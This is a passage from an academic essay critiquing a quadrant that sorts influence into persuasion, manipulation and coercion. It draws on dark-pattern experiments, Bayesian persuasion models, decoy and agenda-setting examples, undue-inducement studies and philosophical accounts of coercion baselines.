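The tablets are as effective as they were before the conversation, so the doctor has changed only Omar's perception. Omar now has no acceptable alternative to the surgery, because without it he will die. On a literal reading of the axes, this is manipulation, because Omar's perception has changed and he has no choice. But the doctor has clearly not manipulated Omar. Zardiashvili's definition, unlike the axes, gives the right answer, because it requires a manipulator to hide something and the doctor hid nothing.

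An obvious reply is that the doctor only revealed Omar's lack of alternatives. Omar had just as few ways to survive before the doctor spoke. Zardiashvili describes the axis as showing "the effect of the change" that the agent makes, and the doctor's warning didn't remove a treatment. Faden and Beauchamp similarly discuss warnings and predictions under persuasion.

The reply is right, but accepting it means rewording the column, because Zardiashvili also says that persuasion leaves the target with acceptable alternatives. Omar has none, so on that wording the doctor hasn't persuaded him either. The column should record whether the agent took away some or all of the target's choice, not whether the target has a choice afterwards.

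This changes the verdict on one of Zardiashvili's examples of coercion, in which a teacher truthfully announces a new university policy that students who join online will count as absent. If the university made the policy without the teacher's help, the university took away the students' option of joining online without penalty. The teacher, like Omar's doctor, may only have told them that it was gone.

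The rewording also shows that acceptable alternatives don't help classify cases in the top row of the quadrant, because someone who changes only what a target believes hasn't removed any real option. Classification there depends on whether the agent has damaged the target's ability to choose, which for Zardiashvili means hiding something essential. Omar's doctor has improved Omar's ability to choose, but the same words would have damaged it if the doctor had known that the tablets would work too. An official who wants to separate persuasion with reasons from manipulation could therefore skip the question about choice and ask what the agent hid.

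### Success and the problem of proof

Zard calls manipulation a success concept, but it isn't clear what counts as success. When a target does what the agent wanted, Zardiashvili calls it manipulation provided only that the agent intended this outcome, something essential stayed hidden, and the agent knew the method was likely to exploit a vulnerability. None of these conditions requires the influence to have made a difference to what the target did. Read literally, they imply that the gym salesman manipulated Nadia even if she had made up her mind before he mentioned the fee.

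But under Zardiashvili's definition, manipulation is also a "successful" attempt to influence, which suggests that the influence must at least have contributed to what the target did. An investigator would then need to know how the target would have decided without it. Zardiashvili says, correctly, that nobody has to be certain of this to define manipulation, but a court deciding whether a company manipulated a particular customer needs some evidence about it.

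### How many people a design can move

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, measured how often a website's design changes what people choose. Strahilevitz (2022) describes the method in slides of the same title, published by California's privacy regulator. The researchers recruited a sample of American adults that resembled the country's online population. Participants spent about ten minutes answering questions about themselves and their views on privacy. The researchers then told them, falsely, that an algorithm had found them especially concerned about privacy, and that the researchers had signed them up for a data protection plan. Under the plan, they would pay a monthly fee after a free trial but could cancel at any time.

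Chance decided which of three versions of the offer each participant saw:

- **Control:** participants could simply accept or decline.
- **Mild dark patterns:** they could choose "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options". Anyone who chose "Other options" then had to decline by selecting a statement that they did not wish to protect their data or credit history.
- **Aggressive dark patterns:** people who declined on those screens also had to get through up to three screens of information with ten-second countdowns. A last prompt then asked for confirmation, and choosing "No, cancel" counted as accepting the plan.

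Afterwards, participants rated how free they had felt to refuse, where 7 meant perfectly free. The researchers then told them about the deception.

| Version | Accepted the plan | Minimum share of acceptances due to the design | Felt freedom to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | – | 6.2 |
| Mild | 26% | 58% | 5.8 |
| Aggressive | 42% | 74% | 4.7 |

The third column is calculated from the second. If 100 people see the mild version and 26 accept, about 11 of the 100 would have accepted the control version, because random assignment makes the groups similar. So at most 11 of the 26 would have accepted anyway, and at least 15 of them (58%) accepted because of the design. The real number could be higher, because the design may also have put off some people who would have accepted the control version.

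By the same calculation, at least 31 of the 42 acceptances in the aggressive version were due to the design. About 11% of the people who saw that version left the survey. If we count them as declining, the acceptance rate falls to 37% and the minimum share of acceptances due to the design falls to 70%.

These figures don't identify any of the 15 people. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody observed what the same person would have done with another. The participants' moods don't help much either, because the dark patterns had no effect on mood among those who accepted the plan and worsened it only among those who declined. A regulator could use such an experiment to show that a design had changed thousands of decisions, but not that it had changed any particular customer's.

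We also can't assume that all 15 were manipulated in Zard's sense. Anyone can see the label "recommended", and the second screen makes refusing slightly harder, which on the quadrant is a change in the person's options. The experiment measured the effect of the whole design, not only of whatever it hid.

It also gives some reason to doubt that the people who accepted had *no* choice. Of the people who saw the mild version, 74% declined, and on average participants felt almost as free to refuse as the control group did. This isn't conclusive, because one person may easily decline an offer that another finds very hard to refuse, and people can feel free even when someone is steering them.

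Luguri and Strahilevitz's second experiment, with 3,777 adults, suggests that people do differ in this way. Among people with no education beyond high school, dark patterns raised the acceptance rate from 7.2% to 17.8%. Among people with at least a bachelor's degree, it rose only from 17.8% to 22%. By the same calculation as before, the designs account for at least 60% of the acceptances in the first group, but possibly only 19% in the second. This difference can be shown on a scale but not in a column marked "no choice".

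One part of the second experiment fits "no choice" much better. After participants had made a selection, the researchers asked roughly half of them whether they would "prefer not to decline" the service. Of those asked, 33.4% said yes, which meant accepting the service. But only half of them later reported that they had accepted, and the rest had signed up without realising it.

By asking participants what they thought they had done, the researchers in this case could identify people whom the question had probably tricked. These participants had never decided to accept the plan, which is different from weighing it up badly. They could have declined with one click, but they didn't know which one.

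### Whether people think they would have a choice

In *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025) asked 164 people in the UK to imagine someone trying to get them to do something they might be reluctant to do, such as handing over money, working for free or stealing from their employer. The participants rated how much choice they would have if this person used each of 40 techniques, including jokes, flattery, guilt and threats.

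For each technique, participants rated from 1 to 7 how harmful it was, how well it would work on them, how hidden the speaker's intentions would be and how much choice they would have. They also placed it on a scale from 1 (persuasion) through 4 (manipulation) to 7 (coercion). The researchers expected participants to say that manipulative and coercive techniques would leave them with less choice and hide more of the speaker's intentions.

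The researchers then used a statistical method that groups similar ratings. It produced two clusters, which they called "Persuasion" and "Manipulative-Coercion". Neither contained manipulation alone. Eighteen techniques belonged mainly to the persuasion cluster and 12 to the other, while 10, including emotional pleas and promises of rewards, did not clearly belong to either.

Perceived choice did little to separate the techniques. Muir and colleagues first averaged it with effectiveness and used that average as one of the measures for forming clusters. The average contributed so little that they removed it and grouped the ratings by harm, hiddenness and position on the persuasion-coercion scale. They then compared how much choice people thought they would have in each cluster.

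| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Persuasion cluster | Manipulative-coercion cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 2.22 | 4.89 |
| Hidden intentions | 4.12 | 2.53 |
| Lack of choice | 3.05 | 3.61 |

Muir and colleagues found that people reported slightly less choice in the manipulative-coercion cluster, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). There may still be a difference, since the gap is in the expected direction and the clusters contain about 6,200 ratings. People distinguished these techniques much more by harm than by choice. Even threats scored only 4.31 for lack of choice, compared with 3.33 for logical reasons.

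The hiddenness result was the opposite of what the researchers had expected. People thought that friendliness, humour and personal disclosure would hide a speaker's intentions most, but regarded these techniques as fairly harmless persuasion. They rated making someone feel guilty as close to manipulation (4.49) but thought its purpose would be fairly obvious (3.13 for hiddenness). This fits the hidden-influence theory less well than it fits Noggle's and Barnhill's view that an open guilt trip can be manipulative.

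The survey is weaker evidence against the quadrant's "no choice" column. Muir and colleagues put manipulation halfway between persuasion and coercion, so participants could not say that it was a different kind of influence from either. Participants also knew from the start that the speaker wanted something from them, which manipulators often conceal.

The survey measured how much choice people think they would have. Zardiashvili says manipulated people often have an illusion of choice, so they might rate a manipulative technique highly for choice because it works. The moderate score for threats is harder to reconcile with the claim that coerced people know they have no acceptable alternative, but participants may have imagined fairly mild threats.

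Researchers could test the column more directly by covertly influencing a real decision, revealing what they had hidden, and letting people decide again. Those who changed their minds would have good reason to say they had lost something because of the influence. A comparison group given only a second chance to decide would show how many people change their minds anyway.

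## Whether changing options can be separated from changing perception

The quadrant's other axis separates influences that change a target's options from those that change how the target perceives them. The philosopher Joseph Raz made much the same distinction in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), arguing that coercion interferes with people's options, whereas manipulation leaves their options alone and perverts the way they decide. By this standard, Ruth interferes with Daniel's options when she threatens to throw out his furniture, and she perverts the way he decides when she forges the council's letter.

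Economists make a similar division. Luo (2025), in *Paying and Persuading*, writes that they have long recognised two ways to motivate people, payments and strategic information. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, lists three: changing people's incentives, making an action easier for them, and giving them information. Kamenica counts both payments and threats of violence as incentives, so incentives and information match the quadrant's two rows, but making an action easier has no row of its own.

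### A model of the two levers

Suppose a student can attend a class in person or join online, and picks the option with the higher expected value. To find an option's expected value, the student multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

V(option) = p₁ × v₁ + p₂ × v₂ + …

An agent can change the student's options by adding or removing some, or by changing what their outcomes are really worth. It can also change the student's perception of the options by altering what the student believes about them, which outcomes the student notices, or how much weight the student gives those outcomes.

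Let joining online be worth 6 points. Attending in person is worth 10 points if the discussion is lively and 2 if it isn't, and the student thinks there is a 40% chance that it will be. Attending is therefore worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 points, and the student stays at home. The teacher in Zardiashvili's examples has four ways to change this:

- **The argument** convinces the student that the chance of a lively discussion is 70%.
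- **The cake** adds 2 points to attending.
- **The real policy** takes 5 points from joining online, because the student will count as absent.
- **The invented policy** makes the student believe that joining online will cost 5 points, when it will cost nothing.

| Method | Attending, as the student sees it | Joining online, as the student sees it | Joining online, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 6 | 6 |
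| Argument | 7.6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cake | 7.2 | 6 | 6 |
| Real policy | 5.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Invented policy | 5.2 | 1 | 6 |

The two policies look identical to the student and differ only in the last column. They also harm the student equally, because the student gives up an option that was worth 6 points before the teacher spoke and attends a class worth 5.2.

### Steering a judge through beliefs alone

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask whether one person can steer another who is perfectly rational, knows about the attempt, and faces the same incentives as before. They show that this is possible, using the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict.

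The judge and the prosecutor both start by believing there is a 30% chance the defendant is guilty. The judge cares only about reaching the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but he must report everything he finds.

The prosecutor's best investigation always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty. When the defendant is innocent, it clears him with probability 4/7 and wrongly points to guilt with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, it would point to all 30 who are guilty and to 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this and works out that a defendant the evidence points to has a 50% chance of being guilty. That is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that only 30% are guilty.

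The example doesn't depend on the exact tie. If the investigation cleared one more innocent defendant, it would point to 59 people, 30 of them guilty. The judge would then slightly prefer to convict them.

With no evidence, the judge would acquit everyone and be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the prosecutor's evidence, she correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, so she is again right in 70 cases. The investigation raises the number of convictions from zero to 60 without making her decisions more accurate.

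The prosecutor can arrange the evidence so that the judge's belief in guilt reaches 50% as often as possible, but he can't raise her average belief. Her belief is 50% in 60 of 100 cases and 0% in the other 40, which averages out at the original 30%.

This supports the axis, because the judge can convict or acquit throughout and the value of each verdict never changes. On the quadrant, the prosecutor uses persuasion with reasons, since he hides nothing he knows. Some people will think this is too lenient, because he chose an investigation that would implicate innocent people. That objection concerns the line between persuasion and manipulation, not the line between perception and options.

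### Combining payment and information

Kamenica and Gentzkow separate changing options from changing perception by assuming that the prosecutor cannot affect the judge's payoffs. Luo drops this restriction. In Luo's example, a manager gains 2.5 points if an employee chooses the manager's favourite of two projects. Only one project suits the employee, who gains 1 point from choosing it and loses 2 from choosing the other. The employee thinks there is a one-in-six chance that the manager's favourite is the suitable project, while the manager knows which project is suitable.

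If the manager only pays, the employee needs 2 points to switch, which leaves the manager with 0.5. If the manager only controls information, the best plan is to say in three-quarters of cases that the other project is more suitable, and otherwise to stay silent. The employee knows about this plan, so silence raises the chance that the manager's favourite is suitable to two-thirds, which is enough for the employee to switch. This plan earns the manager 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625 points on average.

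The manager does better by combining the two. Staying silent in half of all cases raises the chance to only one-third, but the employee will then accept the project for 1 point. The manager earns 0.5 × (2.5 − 1) = 0.75 points.

In this plan, neither the silence nor the payment would work alone. An employee who thinks the chance is one-third won't take the project without payment, and an employee who thinks it is one-sixth won't take it for 1 point. We can still say which part of the plan is payment and which is information, but not how much each contributes to the result. Luo points out that Uber also combines the two, by varying drivers' pay and telling them only some of the details of a trip.

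### Real guns and fake guns

The student in the model decides using only the columns the student can see, so a policy that was in force but unannounced would not bring anyone to class. Threats and offers therefore work only if the target believes them. A critic could conclude from this that the quadrant's bottom row is a special case of the top row.

Suppose two men rob two shops. One has a loaded gun and would use it, while the other has a convincing replica. Both cashiers expect to die if they refuse, so both empty the till. On the quadrant, the first robbery is coercion and the second is manipulation, because the second cashier could have refused without being shot. Susser and colleagues treat a fake gun in the same way. But it would be odd to say that the second cashier wasn't coerced.

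A third robber has a loaded gun but would never fire it. His victim could also have refused safely, so he is a manipulator too. To classify a robbery, we would have to know what the robber would have done if the cashier had refused, and he may not know that himself. If there was a one-in-ten chance that he would shoot, but he convinced the cashier that he certainly would, then he has added a real and unacceptable risk to refusing and has also lied about its size.

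One way to avoid these results is to classify threats by what the agent says will happen rather than by what would actually happen. All three robbers would then be coercers, but so would the teacher who invents an attendance policy. Zardiashvili would also have to give up the claim that all deception is manipulation.

A better solution is to let one act belong in two boxes. The man with the replica coerces the cashier with a lie, and the cashier can complain about both the threat and the lie. The axis is still useful, because it matters to the cashier whether the gun is real. If a customer whispered "it's a toy", a cashier facing the replica could safely refuse, but one facing a real gun would be in danger if he believed it and refused.

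### Manipulating people and manipulating situations

Joel Rudinow and Claudia Mills distinguish manipulating a person from manipulating a situation. Susser and colleagues, citing Mills, explain that manipulating a person interferes with their psychological processes, while manipulating their situation interferes with the options available to them. This is close to the quadrant's distinction between changing perception and changing options, except that both count as manipulation.

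Early in their article, Susser and colleagues distinguish changing people's options from changing their perceptions, but a footnote says that they will complicate the distinction later. They later argue that it has limits because manipulators often change people's situation to interfere with how they decide. For example, an advertiser might make an advertisement look like a news story so that readers judge it as news. They conclude that neither the person nor the situation can be analysed without the other.

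This conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. If someone changes a situation to affect how a person thinks, we can still say that the situation is what they changed. But the argument does show that the quadrant has no obvious place for changes to options that work by distorting perception.

In the decoy effect, adding an option changes how people see the existing ones. Suppose a cinema sells small popcorn for £3 and large popcorn for £7. Few people buy the large, so the manager adds a medium for £6.50. Hardly anyone buys the medium, but it makes the large look like a bargain, and sales of the large rise.

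In the model, adding an option that nobody wants can't change which of the other options has the highest value. So if customers switch from small to large popcorn when the manager adds an unwanted medium, the medium must have changed how they weigh the other two. The manager changed the options, but this affected customers' choices by changing their perception.

The quadrant's procedure would classify this as persuasion with incentives, because the manager changed the customers' options and left them with acceptable alternatives. But the manager hasn't given anyone an incentive to buy large popcorn, which costs the same as before and contains no more. If customers don't realise why the medium size is there, the influence is hidden and could count as manipulation under both Zardiashvili's definition and the one in Susser and colleagues' article. The quadrant is therefore inconsistent with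 Zardiashvili's definition, which accompanies it.

### Winning by changing the agenda

In *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), the political scientist William Riker described politicians who win by rearranging the situation without changing anyone's mind. For example, they introduce a new alternative or change the order of the votes. Riker called this art "heresthetic".

Suppose three councillors have to choose one project to fund:

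| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Pool | Library | Park |
| Ben | Library | Park | Pool |
| Cora | Park | Pool | Library |

Three voters who always vote for the project they prefer might choose a pool over a library by two votes to one, the library over a park, and the park over the pool. A chair who wants the park can therefore begin with a vote between the pool and the library. The pool wins, and then loses to the park. By starting with a different pair, the chair could get either of the other projects chosen.

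The chair has changed only which options the councillors face in each vote. The chair hasn't told them anything new about the projects, changed what they want, or paid or threatened them. People readily call this manipulation, but on the quadrant it would have to be an incentive or coercion, and neither word fits.

The chair's plan depends on the councillors not thinking ahead. If Asha realises that the pool will lose to the park in the second vote, she can vote for the library in the first. The library then beats the pool and later the park, so she gets her second choice instead of her third. Although the chair has changed only the options, the plan works only if Asha fails to see its purpose.

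### Where nudges fit

Nudges are by definition not coercive. Thaler and Sunstein's definition, which Susser and colleagues quote, also rules out significant changes to people's economic incentives.

When a surgeon mentions the survival rate instead of the death rate, the probabilities and values in the model stay the same, and only the weight the patient gives them changes. This nudge therefore belongs in the perception row, although the surgeon has not given the patient a new reason to have the operation.

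Other nudges are harder to place. A cafeteria manager who moves the cakes slightly out of reach makes them both less prominent and a little harder to get. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar feature of Uber's app, which lines up a driver's next ride before the current one ends. This makes it slightly harder to refuse the ride than to take it. Drivers can turn the feature off, but it comes back on after each break.

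Uber's automatic queuing changes drivers' options, because they must take an extra step to stop. It may also affect how they decide, because they have less time to think. Uber could separate these effects by making it as easy to refuse as to accept for some drivers, giving others more time to decide, and comparing how many in each group keep driving. Susser and colleagues don't consider the feature obviously manipulative, since drivers probably understand what is happening.

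Some nudges change neither incentives nor information. Kamenica's example is teaching drivers to open the car door with the hand farther from it, which makes them turn and see whether a bicycle is coming. Most drivers already want to avoid hitting cyclists, so they don't need a reason or a reward, only an easier way to do it. The quadrant would have to treat this teaching as one of its two kinds of persuasion, although it is closer to helping drivers than to persuading them.

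### Two families of dark patterns

Researchers who study dark patterns have arrived at a division much like the quadrant's. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, reviewed 20 academic papers, along with laws, proposed legislation and official reports from the United States and Europe. They found 19 definitions of dark patterns with no single idea in common. But they could describe the designs themselves with six attributes, which they sorted into two families:

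| Family | Attribute | What the design does |
|---|---|---|
| Modifying the decision space | Asymmetric | Makes some choices more burdensome than others |
| | Restrictive | Removes choices that users should have |
| | Disparate treatment | Puts one group of users at a disadvantage |
| | Covert | Hides how it influences users |
| Manipulating the flow of information | Deceptive | Causes false beliefs |
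| | Information hiding | Obscures or delays necessary information |

The review shows why both families are useful. Some of its definitions require a dark pattern to be misleading, but many well-known dark patterns are completely truthful. For example, a website might openly refuse to create an account for anyone who won't accept marketing emails. A regulator who looked only for false or missing information would overlook this practice.

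Investigators can sometimes tell the two families apart. With a countdown timer on a shopping website, they can wait to see whether the offer ends when the timer reaches zero. If it does, the deadline changes the shopper's options, and if it doesn't, the timer changes only the shopper's beliefs, like the teacher's invented policy. An earlier study by Mathur and different colleagues found that more than 40% of the timers either restarted when they ran out or made no difference to the offer.

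Mathur and colleagues classify covert designs among those that change the decision space, whereas the quadrant associates hidden influence with perception. Their examples include the decoy effect and a shop that adds a "free" magazine subscription to a customer's basket to make the total discount look larger.

Mathur and colleagues also count guilt and confusion as burdens on an option. They call "confirmshaming", or wording the refusal so that users feel guilty about choosing it, asymmetric because it burdens only one of the choices. On the quadrant, the same wording would count as changing the user's perception.

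We could reasonably say either that refusing is now worse because the user would feel guilty, or that guilt has made the user undervalue refusing. In the model, taking 2 points from the real value of refusing has the same effect on the choice as making the user underestimate it by 2 points, so we can't tell from the choice alone which has happened. The same is true of Janice, whose father makes her feel guilty about going to Brazil. Her guilt is part of what going would be like if she would feel miserable throughout the holiday, but it has mainly distorted her judgment if it would disappear as soon as the plane took off.

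The agreement between the two schemes is only modest evidence for the axis. Mathur and colleagues had read the work on hidden influence that the quadrant is based on, and were organising other people's examples. They did not test whether independent judges would sort the designs the same way.

### Whether larger payments change what people look at

Incentives may also change how people inform themselves. Many countries limit payments to egg donors and participants in medical research, partly because lawmakers fear that large sums will lead people to ignore the risks. Ethicists call this "undue inducement". If the lawmakers are right, these payments change people's perception as well as their options.

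In *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, Ambuehl (2024) tested this by paying 671 American undergraduates to eat insects, including mealworms and mole crickets. Each student was randomly assigned a payment of $3 or $30. The students knew both amounts and that the assignment was random. Otherwise, they might have taken a high payment as a sign that the insects were especially disgusting.

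Before deciding whether to eat insects, students in the main condition chose between a video about why they might want to and one about why they might not. The higher payment raised the share who chose the encouraging video from 81.2% to 88.7%. Students also selected shorter clips. On average, they chose 0.86 more encouraging clips than discouraging ones at the lower payment, and 1.31 more at the higher payment. Both differences were statistically significant, though neither was large.

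The effect of the information on the students' decisions is less certain. The higher payment raised the share willing to eat the insects from 38% to 71% among students who could choose a video, and from 36% to 59% among those who couldn't. The first increase was 10 percentage points larger, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.105).

In the second experiment, 406 participants could accept a payment of between €20 and €80 in return for risking a loss of €100. They first chose one of two advisers. The "Bold Advisor" always recommended accepting when the loss was not going to happen, and sometimes when it was. The "Cautious Advisor" always recommended refusing when the loss was going to happen, and sometimes when it wasn't. Higher payments made people more likely to choose the Bold Advisor, and this choice affected whether they accepted the payment.

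Ambuehl shows that a perfectly rational person could do the same, so this need not be wishful thinking. Someone who accepts €20 and then loses €100 is €80 worse off, while someone who wrongly refuses misses out on only €20. When the payment is €80, wrongly accepting costs €20 and wrongly refusing costs €80. It therefore makes sense to worry more about wrongly refusing as the payment rises, and to choose the adviser who helps avoid that mistake.

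Ambuehl also examined whether the larger payments led to worse decisions. After agreeing or refusing to eat the insects, the students had to look at, touch and smell them, and then state the lowest payment they would accept. If a student had agreed to eat an insect for $30 but now wanted $45, the decision had cost the student $15. About a fifth of decisions in the $3 group were mistakes of this kind, compared with just under a tenth in the $30 group.

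A second analysis allowed for the possibility that the payments and videos had influenced the students' stated prices. Here, the higher payment increased both gains and losses. But however much weight Ambuehl gave to the losses, the results never justified allowing the low payment while banning the high one. In the second experiment, mistakes were common but did not vary much with the payment.

Payments may also change who takes part. *Who Opts In?* (Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart, 2022) found in experiments that participation payments especially attract people who find it harder to learn about what they are agreeing to. A larger payment could therefore bring in more people who are poorly informed without making anyone less informed.

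These experiments show that changing people's options can change what they look at and whom they listen to, but not that it distorts their judgment.

### Sorting by means

Zardiashvili could reply that this axis sorts influences by what the agent changes, and that their effects belong on the other axis. A threat would then count as changing options even though it works only if the target believes it, because the robber has made refusing dangerous. A payment would also count, even though it leads people to choose a different video, because the experimenter has changed only the price.

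This is a good reply to most of the objections, and it gives investigators something to check, since they can read the university's rules or watch a timer run out.

The reply works less well for the popcorn example. If the axis sorts influence by its means, adding a medium popcorn changes the options, so it has to count as an incentive. Yet it doesn't give anyone a reason to buy the large one. Similarly, in cases like Riker's, the chair changes only the agenda but relies on the councillors not seeing why.

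Zardiashvili could solve this problem by also asking whether each change in options would give a target who fully understood it a reason to do what the agent wants. The cake and the real attendance policy pass this test, but the medium popcorn and the chair's agenda fail it. Once Asha understands the agenda, she has a reason to vote for the library instead. Hidden changes to options could then count as manipulation, but manipulation would no longer fit in a single box of the quadrant.

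## Where an incentive becomes coercion

On the quadrant, Ruth's cash is an incentive because Daniel has an acceptable alternative to taking it, and her threat to throw out his furniture is coercion because he has no acceptable alternative to giving in. This seems right if Ruth offers three months' rent and Daniel can't afford new furniture. The classification is less clear if she offers him a million pounds or threatens never to lend him her ladder again.

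### Irresistible incentives and acceptable alternatives

Zardiashvili's line between incentives and coercion comes from two philosophers. In 1978, Joel Rudinow described coercion in terms of irresistible incentives, which a person could refuse only through "heroism, madness, or something similarly extraordinary". Allen Wood asks whether the coercer has eliminated every acceptable alternative. Susser and colleagues treat these as the same point in different words. Zardiashvili also uses them interchangeably, and compares coercion to the offer nobody can refuse in *The Godfather*.

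A robber with a gun coerces his victim by both tests, since it would take a hero to refuse and death is not an acceptable alternative. But the tests give different results for the million pounds. Daniel would be mad to turn it down, so the incentive is irresistible by Rudinow's test. Yet he could turn it down and be no worse off, like the owner of the shoes in Cohen's example, so he has an acceptable alternative and Ruth hasn't coerced him by Wood's test.

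Wood's test gives the better answer here, because making someone a very good offer doesn't force them to accept it. Ambuehl makes a similar point about undue inducement, the worry that large payments cloud people's judgment. If an offer is so good that a clear-headed person would accept it, accepting it isn't a sign of clouded judgment.

"Irresistible" can also describe an offer that people want to refuse but can't bring themselves to. Gorin's recovering alcoholic might find a drink irresistible in this sense, although she would be much better off without it. Whether large payments ever work like this is partly an empirical question.

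### Who decides what is acceptable

Suppose Ruth threatens to cut off the heating in January unless her tenants move out. One tenant, Daniel, can stay with his sister until a court orders Ruth to turn the heating back on. The couple upstairs have a newborn baby and no family nearby. The same threat could leave Daniel with an acceptable alternative to complying but the couple with none.

Susser and colleagues allow for such differences but deny that what is acceptable depends on people's own beliefs or feelings. They quote Wood, who says there is sometimes "an objective fact of the matter". On this view, Daniel's dislike of his sister's cooking isn't enough to make the threat coercive.

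In the philosopher Joel Feinberg's 1986 theory, a threat coerces if it puts enough pressure on the target, and the amount of pressure depends on how unwelcome the target judges the consequences to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coercion mentions the troubling result that someone with a dire fear of being patted on the back could be coerced by the threat of a pat. Kiener explains that Serena Olsaretti instead uses an objective list of needs to decide what is unacceptable.

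An objective list is easier for a regulator to apply, since officials can't investigate every customer's fears. But the result about the pat is less troubling than it looks, because if an agent knows about the phobia and deliberately uses it, the fear is part of the target's situation, just as the baby is part of the couple's.

Other threats are trivial for almost everyone. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, represents the difference with a threshold. A threat coerces only if

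u(comply) − u(refuse) ≥ n

where u(comply) is how well things go for the target who gives in and escapes the penalty, u(refuse) is how well they go for the target who refuses and suffers it, and n is some amount above zero. For "your money or your life", the difference is enormous. For "your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together", it is negative, because losing the money is worse than having to untie a knot.

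Zimmerman's third example is the threat "your $199 or I'll throw ink on your $200 white blazer". Giving in saves the victim only a dollar. Zimmerman isn't sure whether this is coercion and doubts that anyone can say exactly where the threshold lies.

The blazer example also shows that "acceptable" is ambiguous. The victim may find a ruined blazer unacceptable, so the threat seems coercive if we look only at what happens when they refuse. But giving in means losing $199, which is about as bad, so the threat gives them hardly any reason to comply.

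The quadrant handles the shoelace threat fairly well. The victim has an acceptable alternative, so the threat isn't coercion. But if a timid victim paid, the threat would count as persuasion with incentives, the same category as a teacher's offer of cake. The category includes both small threats and friendly offers because neither axis measures whether a proposal is good or bad news for the target.

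Zimmerman's threshold can't separate them either, since accepting a million pounds also leaves someone far better off than refusing it. He therefore adds that coercers make their targets considerably worse off than they would have been in some other situation, which philosophers call the baseline.

### Threats, offers and baselines

Most philosophers who use baselines are responding to Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version of his account, a coercer wants to stop someone from doing something and credibly says that doing it will have a consequence that makes it less attractive. The person then refrains, partly to make that consequence less likely.

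A threat and an ordinary offer can have the same structure. A robber will hurt a passer-by unless she hands over her valuables, and a travel company won't give a customer a holiday unless he pays. Even the words can be the same, since a drug company could also say "your money or your life" to a patient.

To tell a threat from an offer, we imagine that the target refuses and compare the result with the baseline. A passer-by who refuses the robber gets hurt, which wouldn't normally happen to her, so the robber has made a threat. A customer who refuses to pay gets no holiday, but companies don't normally give holidays away, so the company has made an offer.

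"Normally" can refer to what we predict will happen or to what morally ought to happen. Nozick separates the two with the case of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day the owner says he won't beat the slave tomorrow if the slave does a certain task. Refusing would leave the slave no worse off than usual, so by the predicted baseline the proposal is an offer. By the moral baseline it is a threat, because nobody ought to beat him at all.

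Nozick uses whichever of the two baselines the target prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten, so the owner has threatened him. In another of Nozick's cases, which Zimmerman retells, a dealer usually sells an addict a dose for $20, but one day also demands that the addict do something unpleasant. Let us suppose that the dealer morally shouldn't supply the drug at all. The addict would rather have the usual arrangement than no drug, so Nozick takes that arrangement as the baseline and calls the new demand a threat.

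Michael Gorr asked why the target's preferences should matter only when the two baselines differ. But if preferences alone set the baseline, much ordinary business would count as coercive. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most people would prefer free electricity, and against that baseline every warning about an unpaid bill would count as a threat.

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) uses a moral test instead, with two conditions. A proposal is coercive only if refusing it would leave the target worse off than they ought to be, often because the coercer would violate their rights, and if the target has no reasonable choice except to give in. The threat of a beating might meet the second condition when the demand is to sign a contract, but not when the demand is to commit murder.

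The second part resembles Wood's test, so Wertheimer's theory is closer to a stricter version of the quadrant than to a complete alternative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he allowed for several baselines and thought the right one depends on what is at issue.

### A demand for $50

Two cases in Garnett (2018), *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, support Wertheimer's first condition. In both, a customer urgently needs medicine. In the first, a private pharmacist sells it for $50, a fair price that the customer can easily afford. In the second, a publicly funded pharmacist is supposed to provide it for free but demands a $50 kickback.

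Both customers must pay $50 or go without. But Garnett thinks only the second could reasonably demand the money back on the grounds of coercion, because only the second already had a right to the medicine.

Now suppose that the corrupt pharmacist has demanded $50 from every customer for years. The verdict then depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | What the customer gets without paying | Effect of refusing to pay | Verdict |
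|---|---|---|---|
| What usually happens | No medicine | No worse off than the baseline | Offer |
| What the pharmacist ought to do | Free medicine | Worse off than the baseline | Threat |

Neither pharmacist fits easily into the quadrant. Neither customer has an acceptable alternative to paying, so if we ask only whether the target has a choice, the private pharmacist counts as a coercer too. That would be true even if the price were a dollar, because the customer still couldn't do without the medicine.

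The case of Omar, whose doctor truthfully told him that only surgery would save him, suggested that a case's place in the quadrant should depend on whether the agent *took away* the target's choice. By this test, the private pharmacist doesn't coerce the customer, because the pharmacist has given the customer a way to get the medicine. But the slave owner doesn't seem to coerce the slave either. Before the owner spoke, the slave was going to be beaten whatever he did, and now he can avoid it. The test would therefore classify the owner's influence as persuasion with incentives, which can't be right.

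Whether someone has taken away a choice therefore depends on what we count the target as already having. Wertheimer's moral baseline would solve the problem, but Zardiashvili wants to define coercion without moral judgments.

### Coercive offers

Zimmerman's theory may be more useful to Zardiashvili, because it is meant to explain the slave case without referring to anyone's rights. Zimmerman accepts that the slave owner makes an offer but argues that offers can be coercive. He counts an offer as coercive if the target would strongly prefer to have started from some other feasible situation and the person making the offer actively prevents the target from being in it. The slave would much rather be free, and the owner is preventing this, even if someone else originally enslaved him.

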